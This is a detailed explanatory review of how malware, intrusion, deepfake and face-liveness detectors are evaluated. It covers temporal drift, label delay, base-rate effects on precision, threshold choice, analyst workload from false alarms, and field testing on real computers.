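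In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared eight ways of choosing files to label. They tested the updated detectors on Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022 and on Windows files from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the average detection rate of one type of detector, a random forest, with false alarms fixed at 1%.

| Update | Android | Windows |
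|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 56.6% |
| The detector labels the 10% it is surest about | 71.8% | 52.1% |
| Experts label a random 10% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Experts label 10%, chosen by the best method | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| Experts label everything | 83.1% | 86.7% |

Letting the detector label its own training data requires no expert work, but it made the detector perform worse because it then trains on its own wrong labels. It helped only when combined with a small number of expert labels, up to about 2% of the files. The method of choosing which files experts label also matters most when labels are scarce. When experts labeled only 1% of the Android apps, three of the eight methods left the random forest performing slightly worse than with no update.

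The Windows gains from updating are probably larger than a typical company would see. Minnei and colleagues combined collections from 2017 and 2018, and the makers of those collections had chosen harder malware for the second year. A detector without updates therefore faced an artificial jump in difficulty as well as the natural change in malware over time.

All these experiments also assume that developers can get correct labels as soon as they ask, but correct labels often arrive late. Kan and colleagues cite a finding that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle. A company that relies on them must either train on uncertain labels or wait while its detector becomes outdated. The delay also limits testing, because the newest malware, which matters most to a buyer, has the least reliable labels.

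The results of a test in time order apply only to a particular update schedule. A score from four years without updates is too low for a detector that the vendor retrains every month, while a score from a test with monthly retraining is too high for a customer who installs updates once a year. The test should leave the same gap between training and use as the customer will, and include the usual delay in labelling.

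### The case for cross-validation

Kan and colleagues still consider cross-validation useful for estimating performance without drift. Chow and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. If a detector does badly even when its training data covers the same months and families as the test, there is little reason to expect it to do better on later files, so cross-validation can weed out weak methods early. It also avoids relying on a single split that happens to be easy.

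A developer can also compare a detector's cross-validation score with its results in a time-ordered test. DREBIN had a pooled F1 of 0.85 in cross-validation. In time order, its AUT was 0.50 without updates and 0.79 with monthly retraining on all new apps. For DeepDrebin, the corresponding figures were 0.84, 0.49 and 0.82. Pooled F1 and AUT are not quite the same measure, but the results suggest that fresh training data can recover most of the loss. If both detectors had stayed near 0.50 despite monthly retraining, their developers would have had more reason to look for better features or a different method.

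The bound is not mathematically guaranteed, because a later period can happen to be easier than the earlier ones, as 2018 was for all three detectors in the table of lucky years. The bound also assumes that drift is the only difference between the test and real use. If the detector has learned a shortcut, the bound may be far too high to be useful.

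## Turning error rates into expected alarms

Most of a detector's alarms may be false in real use, even if its detection rate and false-alarm rate are the same as in the test. Harmless inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose a filter receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them malicious, and has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms, plus 9,999 false ones from the 999,900 harmless inputs. Its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.9%. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless inputs, the same filter would have a precision of 99%.

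### From the base rate to precision

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The share of all inputs that are malicious and raise an alarm is πd, and the share that are harmless and raise an alarm is (1 − π)f. Precision is the malicious part of the total:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

It is often easier to work with the ratio of true to false alarms:

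true alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × d / f

In the example, π / (1 − π) is 1/9,999 and d / f is 95, so there is one true alarm for every 105 false ones. Detecting all 100 malicious inputs would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Lowering the false-alarm rate raises precision much more, as the table shows for the same million inputs and 95% detection.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Precision on a balanced test | Accuracy | AUC |
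|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.975 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.970 |
| 3% | 29,997 | 0.3% | 96.9% | 97.0% | 0.960 |

A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate in testing could have a 3% rate after a distribution shift, for example when a company starts using a new file format. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate would have to be about 0.01%.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to network security. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Axelsson compared published results for existing detectors and found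 that several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions, but the conclusion would be much the same with five or ten a day.

The result also depends on what counts as one input. Axelsson grouped the million records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per record could mean almost 1% per event, so a buyer needs to know whether a vendor's rate is per packet, per file or per session.

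### Test sets with too much malware

Kan and colleagues measured how the base rate affects Android malware detectors. They kept the same malicious apps in the test set and removed harmless ones at random, which raised the share of malware from 10% to 90%. The detection rate stayed about the same because the malicious apps were the same kind throughout. Precision rose because fewer harmless apps remained to cause false alarms, and F1 rose with it.

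When DREBIN's training data contained 10% malware, its F1 rose only from 0.47 on the test with 10% malware to 0.53 on the test with 90%. When the training data contained 90% malware, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.80. The second pair of scores fits a detection rate of about 68% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which would give a precision of 27% on the test with 10% malware and 97% on the test with 90%. The version trained on 10% malware misses about two thirds of malicious apps, so its F1 could not rise much above 0.5 even if all its alarms were true. A researcher who used the unrealistic test with 90% malware would therefore choose the version trained on 90% malware, which flags about one harmless app in five.

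Tests with a high share of attacks are still common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of programs that check records of AI agents' actions for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. One of the researchers' own detectors had an AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%.

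Precision also depends on the kind of harmless input. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% at the same 2% attack rate. The formula therefore gives an accurate result only if the user enters an accurate false-alarm rate.

### Which measures to ask for

Accuracy and AUC can both look good for a filter that raises too many false alarms. The filter with 9,999 false alarms a day is 99.0% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate. AUC compares one malicious input with one harmless input at a time, so it doesn't reflect how many there are of each. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent about 9,000 false alarms a day but raise the filter's AUC by less than 0.005.

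Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and detection rate together. They also suggest calculating the AUC only over false-alarm rates that users could tolerate. If a test set contains too much malware, they prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the detector's labels match the true ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement. But MCC also depends on the base rate, so the filter with 1% false alarms would have an MCC of 0.94 on a balanced test and 0.09 in use.

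It is safer to ask for the detection rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the customer will use, and calculate precision from those. If a paper reports only precision P and detection rate d, a reader who knows the share of malware in the test can work out the false-alarm rate:

f = d × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

DREBIN had a detection rate of 84.6% and a precision of 93.0% in the test with 1,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 0.64%. If only 0.8% of apps were malicious, as in Chow and colleagues' random sample from Google Play, precision would fall to about 52%.

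Users seldom know the base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a plausible range. In its example, a defence that detects 90% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% if 0.1% are.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect made-up references in papers, says that the ranking of tools carries over to any base rate. This is true if the ranking is by precision, because the tool with the higher d / f has the higher precision at every base rate, but it isn't true of F1, as the two versions of DREBIN show. A high rank also doesn't guarantee good precision. If 1% to 2% of references were made up, even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each made-up reference it caught. GPT-5.1 would do much worse, since at 2% only 4% of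 the references it flagged would be made up.

A small gain in detection can come with many more false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's, because the combination has 9.4 times the false-alarm rate. These figures imply that the combination catches only about 6% more generated images than the single detector does.

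A buyer can also start from the number of alarms staff can handle. If staff can check 200 a day, the filter in the example can raise about 105 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. The buyer should then ask the vendor for the detection rate at that false-alarm rate.

### Why the threshold may not hold

The vendor's answer is reliable only if the developers chose the threshold without using the test data. On any test set, they can find a threshold that gives almost exactly the false-alarm rate they want, but that threshold will give a different rate on new inputs. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, report that all the earlier malware studies they knew of either chose thresholds on the test set or didn't say how they chose them. When they chose thresholds on separate validation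 data, they found that earlier estimates of the detection rate could be off by 35% or more.

The error is largest at the very low false-alarm rates that companies want. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies often accept at most 0.1% and prefer 0.001% or less. The test set of EMBER2018, a large collection of Windows programs, has 100,000 harmless files. At a rate of 0.001%, the threshold would depend on a single file.

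Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a score that penalises a detector for exceeding its target:

C = detection rate − (actual false-alarm rate − target) / target

The penalty applies only if the actual false-alarm rate is above the target. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.11% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, but −9.1 if it was 0.01%.

Separate validation data does not protect against distribution shift. Biswas's prompt filters, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, flagged up to 46% of those in a new collection. The detection rate can change too. A threshold that Abbasi and colleagues set to catch 80% of attacks caught 68%. A buyer can reset the threshold using its own recent inputs, but someone has to check the highest-scoring ones because some may be malicious.

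Some false alarms persist at any useful threshold. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a company's deployed detector for malicious Office documents. The detector repeatedly flagged 58 harmless, business-critical files, even after several model updates. To clear them all by changing the threshold, the company would have had to accept almost every file as harmless.

### How many harmless samples a claim needs

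A vendor may report that a detector raised no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. This probability is 5% when nf is about 3. Zero false alarms in n trials therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

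If a system raises no false alarms on 300 harmless files, the test supports only a false alarm rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 files with no false alarms, and the 0.01% in the example takes about 30,000. With one false alarm among n files, the upper limit on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 4,700 files.

These numbers assume that the samples are independent. If 3,000 files consist of 300 groups of ten near-copies, and the detector treats all the files in a group alike, the test has only 300 independent trials and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If only 100 of the 3,000 files are spreadsheets, the limit for spreadsheets is 3%.

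The developers must also choose the threshold before the test. If they set it just above the highest score of any harmless file in the sample, that sample will produce no false alarms, whatever the true rate is.

### What false alarms cost

Large organisations often have a security operations centre, where analysts check alarms and respond to attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 people who work in such centres and interviews with 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. One interviewee said that 99% of alarms were false and that analysts still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that this tedious work can lead to burnout and make analysts less responsive to alarms. Only two people in the survey reported using tools based on machine learning, so the complaints mostly concern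 older kinds of detector.

An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false alarms a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues think the disagreement is partly about terminology. Many alarms are "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was looking for, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, one company sold a kind of folding table whose name matched a database command used in attacks, so every sale set off an alarm.

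Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted alerts at the security centre of a US supercomputing facility. Its network monitoring produced 115 million alerts in about four years, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. About 0.01% were linked to successful attacks. Benign triggers made up 49%, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. The facility's network is unusually open, so other centres may have different proportions. Yang and colleagues know of no public benchmark that models benign triggers, so a false-alarm rate measured on a public benchmark may be too low for a real network.

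Experiments on people who check alarms are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes one with 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In one group half of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer and had a median precision of 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they recognised.

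Most of that drop in precision follows from the base rate. Judging by the first group's medians, a typical volunteer recognised 83% of the true alarms and wrongly passed on about 21% of the false ones. With the same error rates on the second group's seven true and 43 false alarms, precision would be about 0.40. Volunteers in both groups also judged about three quarters of the alarms correctly. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms harmed performance, although false alarms may simply take longer to judge.

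In the group with more false alarms, checking each alarm took 21 seconds on average. At that rate, checking the example filter's 10,094 alarms would take about 60 hours of work a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would take six and a half hours, and with 3% about 180 hours. Alarms in real use often take longer to check.

### When later checks make low precision acceptable

A low precision may be acceptable if the alarm only starts a further check. If a second program received the 10,094 alarms and passed on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, analysts would see about 86 true and 100 false alarms a day, a precision of 46%. But the false alarms are harmless inputs that the first detector misclassified as malicious, so the second program may misclassify them too. If it passed on 20% of them, analysts would see about 2,000 false alarms a day and precision would be 4%.

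Second stages can work very well. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested one at a company with more than 50,000 employees. By combining many weak alerts, it found all 592 attacks and raised only two false alarms. However, a second stage cannot detect an attack that the first stage missed. At the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 4 of 11 successful attacks could not be detected from the network alerts.

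Analysts also make mistakes when they check alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six cases from their own security centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alarm was true or false 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations were right. If the 83% rate applied to both true and false alarms, analysts would pass on about 79 true and 1,700 false alarms from the example filter each day.

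Security teams can avoid some of the work without a better model. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of hand-written detection rules, found that rules cause much more work if they do not limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A security centre that applied better design principles reduced its workload without losing coverage.

Checking the remaining alarms is worthwhile, on average, if precision multiplied by the saving from stopping an attack is greater than the cost of a check. At a precision of 0.94%, stopping an attack would have to save more than 106 times the cost of a check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of calling a customer back before a large bank transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Checking only high-value transactions can also raise the base rate, and therefore the precision,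 if attackers concentrate on them.

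## Testing deepfake, face and road-scene recognition on new conditions

Estimates of how many alarms to expect depend on error rates measured in a test. For detectors that work on pictures, video or sound, those rates can change with the equipment and the surroundings. Laboratory data often comes from a few cameras, in good light, with a limited group of people. In use, the camera may be different, the room may be dark, and the person may be older than anyone in the training data. Social networks compress uploads, which removes fine detail that a detector may rely on, and people who make fakes switch to newer software. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, a programme for testing deepfake detectors, therefore recommends training on older fakes and testing on both older and newer ones. It also recommends that tests include poor surveillance footage and files compressed by social media.

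Tests can also miss failures on rare scenes. If one road scene in 10,000 contains an overturned lorry, a random sample of 10,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. A detector that never recognised an overturned lorry would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. To find enough of these scenes for testing, developers have to look for them deliberately or drive very long distances.

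### Deepfakes from social media

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has generated or altered. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected suspicious material that people came across in 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public, and some came from posts that X users had flagged. Seven people labelled the material by tracing original sources, reading fact-checkers' articles and looking for signs such as lips out of step with speech, and they left out items they could not classify. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

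Chandra and colleagues ran nine published detectors on this material and compared the results with each detector's results on the test data from its original paper. They then fine-tuned the detectors (trained them further) on 60% of the new material and tested them on the other 40%.

| Medium | Detector | AUC, original test data | AUC, 2024 material | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
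| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their table gives about 41% for video. Because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect detector whose AUC fell by 50% would do no better than guessing. NIST's *GenAI* page also lists a loss of 45–50% between academic tests and real use, but that range is so close to these 2024 results that it may come from them, so it should not count as a second measurement.

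Fine-tuning restored 76% to 84% of the lost AUC for the audio detectors and a little over half for GenConViT and FTCN. Among the image detectors, only NPR improved much, perhaps because there were fewer than 1,200 training images. These gains may not carry over fully to other material, since the training and test items came from the same services and year and were labelled by the same people.

Seven companies also let Chandra and colleagues test 22 commercial models. The best models had AUCs of 0.79 for video, 0.93 for audio and 0.90 for images. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the highest among six to eight models. A bigger problem is that the audio labels favour commercial detectors. When no source settled whether a recording was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they heard signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

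Chandra and colleagues estimate, from how often the labellers agreed with one another, that human analysts are at least 90% accurate. No commercial model reached that level. The comparison is not quite fair, because the labellers could search the internet for the original of a video, while the detectors had only the file.

Fine-tuning reduced some gaps in accuracy but not others. Before it, GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. Fine-tuning cut that gap to 5%. For videos with an altered object or place instead of an altered face, the gap grew from 17% to 35%. Most video detectors are designed to look for fake faces, and training them on more examples does not change that design. Background music lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned audio detectors by 18%, mostly because they missed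 more fakes.

The collection resembles what fact-checkers see, because they also receive the doubtful cases. A social network that scans every upload would see many easier cases, so error rates there would probably be lower.

### Political fakes and reposted videos

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025, taken from a database of political deepfakes. Twelve academic detectors reached an AUC of at most 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. On images, four commercial tools scored between 0.94 and 0.96, and GPT-5, a general model from OpenAI, scored 0.97. On videos, GPT-5 scored 0.85 and the best of three commercial tools scored 0.78.

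Lin and colleagues also compared the tools with a program that calls everything fake. It is right for 86% of the images and 82% of the videos, because most of the collection is fake. Only four of the nine commercial tools tested on images were more accurate than this program, and none of the three tested on videos were. Poorly chosen thresholds for calling something fake explain part of this. GPT-5 was very good at scoring fake images above genuine ones but still missed 18% of the fakes. Hive Moderation, the commercial tool with the best AUC on videos, missed 66% of the fake ones. Lin and colleagues say at one point that Hive tended to flag genuine videos as fake, but their figures imply that it flagged only about three.

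The percentages also imply that the collection has only 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos. A tool that flagged none of the 32 in either group could still have a true false-alarm rate of 9%. The high scores on images may also be partly due to fact-checkers having already written about these fakes. A product that searches the web, or was trained on such articles, might recognise the picture without being able to detect a new fake.

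The most recent large test, reported in *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), separates two causes of failure. The researchers combined 7,000 fake videos, most of them from recent generators, with 3,000 genuine ones. They compressed each video between one and 20 times to imitate reposting, using settings measured on six social networks and messaging services. Genuine and generated videos in older benchmarks often differ in frame rate or file format, which detectors could use as shortcuts. To prevent this, the researchers gave all videos the same frame rate, matched the lengths of genuine and fake clips, and deleted the files' descriptive data.

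At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best of 18 detectors, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. Skyra-RL caught 11% and the others at most 4%. D3 had the highest AUC, 0.69, but caught only 1.3% of the fakes, hardly more than the 1% that guessing would catch.

Detectors did worse on new material and after compression. Changing the generators and subjects lowered Skyra-RL's AUC from 0.74 to 0.63 before any compression. The AUC of WaveRep, which looks for fine traces that generators leave in the pixels, fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five rounds of compression. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) also reports that simulated sharing weakens detection.

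Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that extra compression and blurring changed most detectors' AUC by less than 10%. The two results are compatible if most of the damage happens early. The political fakes had already been through social media, and Liu and colleagues found little further change after the fifth round. Sixty per cent of their videos went through at least five rounds, so their figures apply best to clips that people have shared many times. A platform that checks a video at first upload may find more of the fine traces intact.

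*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) uses the output of a general-purpose image model to test how much of a benchmark can be solved without knowledge of forgery. This test serves the same purpose as the trivial baselines for network traffic.

### Live-face checks across datasets

Banks and government services often let people prove their identity with a selfie. A live-face detector, also called a liveness or anti-spoofing check, must detect when the camera is pointed at a printed photo, a screen or a mask. A false alarm means the system rejects a genuine person.

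Researchers commonly use four public datasets: MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU. As *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) explains, they hold out each dataset in turn and train on the other three. They report the half total error rate:

half total error rate = (share of attacks missed + false-alarm rate) / 2

A detector that misses 4% of attacks and rejects 10% of genuine people has a rate of 7%. Guessing gives 50%.

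Without such a test, the scores can be very misleading. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) trained models on one dataset at a time and used a similar average of the two errors. DeepPixBiS, a neural network trained on Replay-Attack, made no errors on that dataset's test images but had error rates of 47% to 61% on other datasets. InternViT-6B, a large image model, averaged 1.6% error within a dataset and about 32% across datasets. A small gap doesn't guarantee quality either. ViT-MSN had a gap of only about 10 points because it was already close to guessing on its own dataset. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025) found accuracies between 35% and 70% in most cross-dataset tests.

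Training on several datasets seems to help a lot. *DIME* (2026) describes a model trained on three datasets that had a half total error rate of 6.7% on a fourth, CASIA-FASD. The models and training methods also differ, so the number of datasets cannot explain the whole improvement.

These tests show that performance drops, but not why. According to *DINOFAS* (2026), datasets differ in their cameras, lighting, image quality, surroundings and types of attack, all of which can affect performance. The four datasets also date from 2012 to 2017, so developers have had years to adjust their methods to them, and vendors may have trained on them. A fair test of a commercial product therefore needs images its developers have never had.

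### Government tests of commercial products

In NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for detecting attempts to fool face recognition, using about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine pictures. When set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine pictures, four algorithms caught every printed photo and screen used to impersonate someone in images that usually showed the edge of the photo or screen and the hands holding it. When the images were zoomed in to hide both, every algorithm made more errors, some of them many more, though the best still missed only 0.5% of attacks. In a separate task, detecting people trying to hide their identity, zooming in raised the lowest miss rate from 0.9% to 6%.

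The algorithms had probably been using the frame and the hands as clues. This is reasonable if attackers leave them in view, but a buyer cannot count on attackers to do so. The type of attack also mattered. In the impersonation task, the best algorithm missed 7% of one undisclosed type and 13% of another. Different algorithms were best at different types, so a customer who buys a single algorithm will do worse overall than a list of the best scores for each type suggests.

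NIST used stored pictures, which made its test repeatable but left out the step where someone takes the selfie. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested that step with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial products, which the vendors had set to give 1% false alarms. Staff guided about half of the volunteers through pictures in office light and in low light. All the volunteers also worked without help, using an app that took the picture automatically.

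Seven products had false-alarm rates below 3% on every phone in office light, compared with four with the automatic app and one in low light. Five products had false-alarm rates that rounded to zero in office light. The table gives each one's rate on its worst phone.

| Product | Office light | Automatic app | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
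| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A buyer who saw only the office results could not have told product G from product C. Results also depended on the phone. In low light, product C rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 but 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The low-light condition was severe, ranging from a dim room to complete darkness. Howard and colleagues measured only false alarms, so a product that accepted everyone, including attackers, would have had a perfect score. Product G's results are therefore encouraging, but they don't show whether it stops attackers.

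DHS later tested products for both false alarms and missed attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on 12 passive products, which judge a picture without asking the person to do anything. Eight had acceptably few false alarms, but only one met the requirement for missed attacks. That product, from Paravision, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine people and missed 1.7% of attacks. Three of six active products, which ask for an action such as blinking or turning the head, also missed few enough attacks.

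Products varied just as widely in an earlier DHS test, summarised in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The median product missed 2% of attacks with photos and screens, while the worst missed 88%. Active products also had a higher error rate for older people (20%) than for people aged 18 to 45 (9%), so a vendor that tests mainly on young staff may underestimate its product's error rate.

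### Traffic signs in production cars

Laboratory work can also make a system look worse than it is. Many researchers have misled academic recognition models by altering traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) tested whether the same alterations would hide signs from four models of production car. The original papers had reported that their alterations worked on other recognition models 51.6% of the time on average. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, alteration and vehicle had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.7%.

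A likely reason the alterations worked less well on commercial systems is that a car contains more than a recognition model. Once a commercial system has read a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car has passed, so it needs to read the sign only once. Poor copies of the alterations are an unlikely explanation, because Wang and colleagues first tested their copies on the academic models and got success rates as high, or nearly as high, as the published ones.

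Suppose a camera gets 20 chances to read a sign as the car approaches, with a 90% chance of failing each time. If the failures were independent, the car would miss the sign only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The real figure would be higher because successive pictures are much alike, but the 90% error rate for single pictures would still exaggerate the danger. For signs that are not there, the error rate for single pictures can understate the danger, because the system may also remember a single false reading.

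The result does not show that the cars are safe, because the alteration worked every time in the other two combinations. An average across vehicles is of little use to someone whose car fails. For one of those two combinations, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

### Whether the best model stays the best

Laboratory scores that are too high may still show which model is best. This is the strongest defence of benchmarks, and vision research supports it well. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, the order of the models hardly changed. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other collections. Models that scored higher on familiar data generally scored higher on new data, whatever their design, settings, training time or amount of training data. If detectors behaved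 this way, a buyer could choose one from a public ranking and would only have to measure its real error rate locally.

Miller and colleagues also report that the relationship was weaker for some artificially distorted pictures and for images of tissue. Underspecification, which lets copies of one model behave differently on new data, can also weaken it.

Security detectors often don't fit the pattern. The three audio detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 were originally tested on the same data, where AASIST and P3 both scored 1.00 and RawNet2 scored 0.99. On the 2024 material, P3 was still first, but AASIST came last and did worse than guessing. After fine-tuning, AASIST was again almost level with P3 and ahead of RawNet2. Three detectors are too few to prove anything, but the old test may have been a better guide to how well each design learns than to how well the finished detector would perform.

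The nine live-face products' rankings in office light and low light were also only weakly related, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.2. However, five products tied in office light, so that ranking carried little information. The ranking of filters for malicious prompts changed from one test to another too.

Two things probably explain the difference from ordinary vision. First, detectors often score so close to 100% on old benchmarks that the differences between them are tiny, while the models in vision studies have a wide range of scores. Second, detectors rely on different clues, and a new condition may destroy one clue but spare another. For example, compression removes the pixel traces that WaveRep uses but does less harm to D3, which tracks changes between frames. Their ranking on clean videos would therefore be a poor guide to which works better on reposted ones.

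## Measuring a detector where it is used

Since results change so much with the conditions, the most direct way to find out how well a detector will work in one place is to measure it there, in a field test. Academic researchers can seldom run field tests for malware, because the data comes from customers' computers and belongs to security companies. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses about a million recordings that one such company collected from Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018.

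A behavioural detector judges a program from a recording of what it did while it ran, such as creating files or starting other programs. Developers usually train and test the detector on recordings made in a sandbox, an isolated test machine where malware can do no harm. Kaya and colleagues trained three published designs on recordings from two commercial sandboxes or from real computers, and tested them on programs that first appeared after the training period. The table gives the detection rate of the best design, with the false alarm rate fixed at 1%.

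| Training recordings | Test recordings | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% |
| Sandbox, with remedies | Real computers | 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% |
| Real computers, with remedies | Real computers | 52% |

Even the 17% is an overestimate, because Kaya and colleagues chose the detector's settings by their results on the real computers. A developer with only one sandbox would have chosen settings that caught 11% or 8%, depending on the sandbox. Testing in the other sandbox would have given some warning, since detection rates there ranged from 18% to 70%.

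### Why the detection rate fell

A security product usually checks a program in stages. It first compares the program with lists of known malware, then inspects the file without running it. The behavioural detector receives only the programs that these stages could not classify, which are harder to classify than average. For example, malware from no known family made up 24% of the malicious programs on the real computers but 5% of those in the sandbox test. Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test to match the mix of malware families on the real computers. The detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, although every recording still came from the sandbox.

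The harmless programs on the real computers were also harder to classify. Nearly 8% of them were updates for Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, while the sandbox test contained two such updates. Defender updates make sensitive changes to the system. When they were the only harmless programs tested, the AUC of the detector trained on real computers fell from 0.875 to 0.626.

Sandbox recordings also lack variety. Kaya and colleagues measured how much recordings differ, on a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean almost nothing in common. Recordings of programs from the maker of the Opera browser differed by 0.05 or 0.07 on average within a sandbox, but by 0.69 between real computers. A detector trained on such uniform data can learn quirks of the sandbox. One sandbox, run by a Chinese company, apparently had the browser Sogou Explorer installed, and some malware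 attaches itself to whatever programs it finds. The browser's name therefore appeared in the recordings of 9% of the training programs, all of them malicious, but only 0.2% of the programs on real computers, none of them malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such artefacts.

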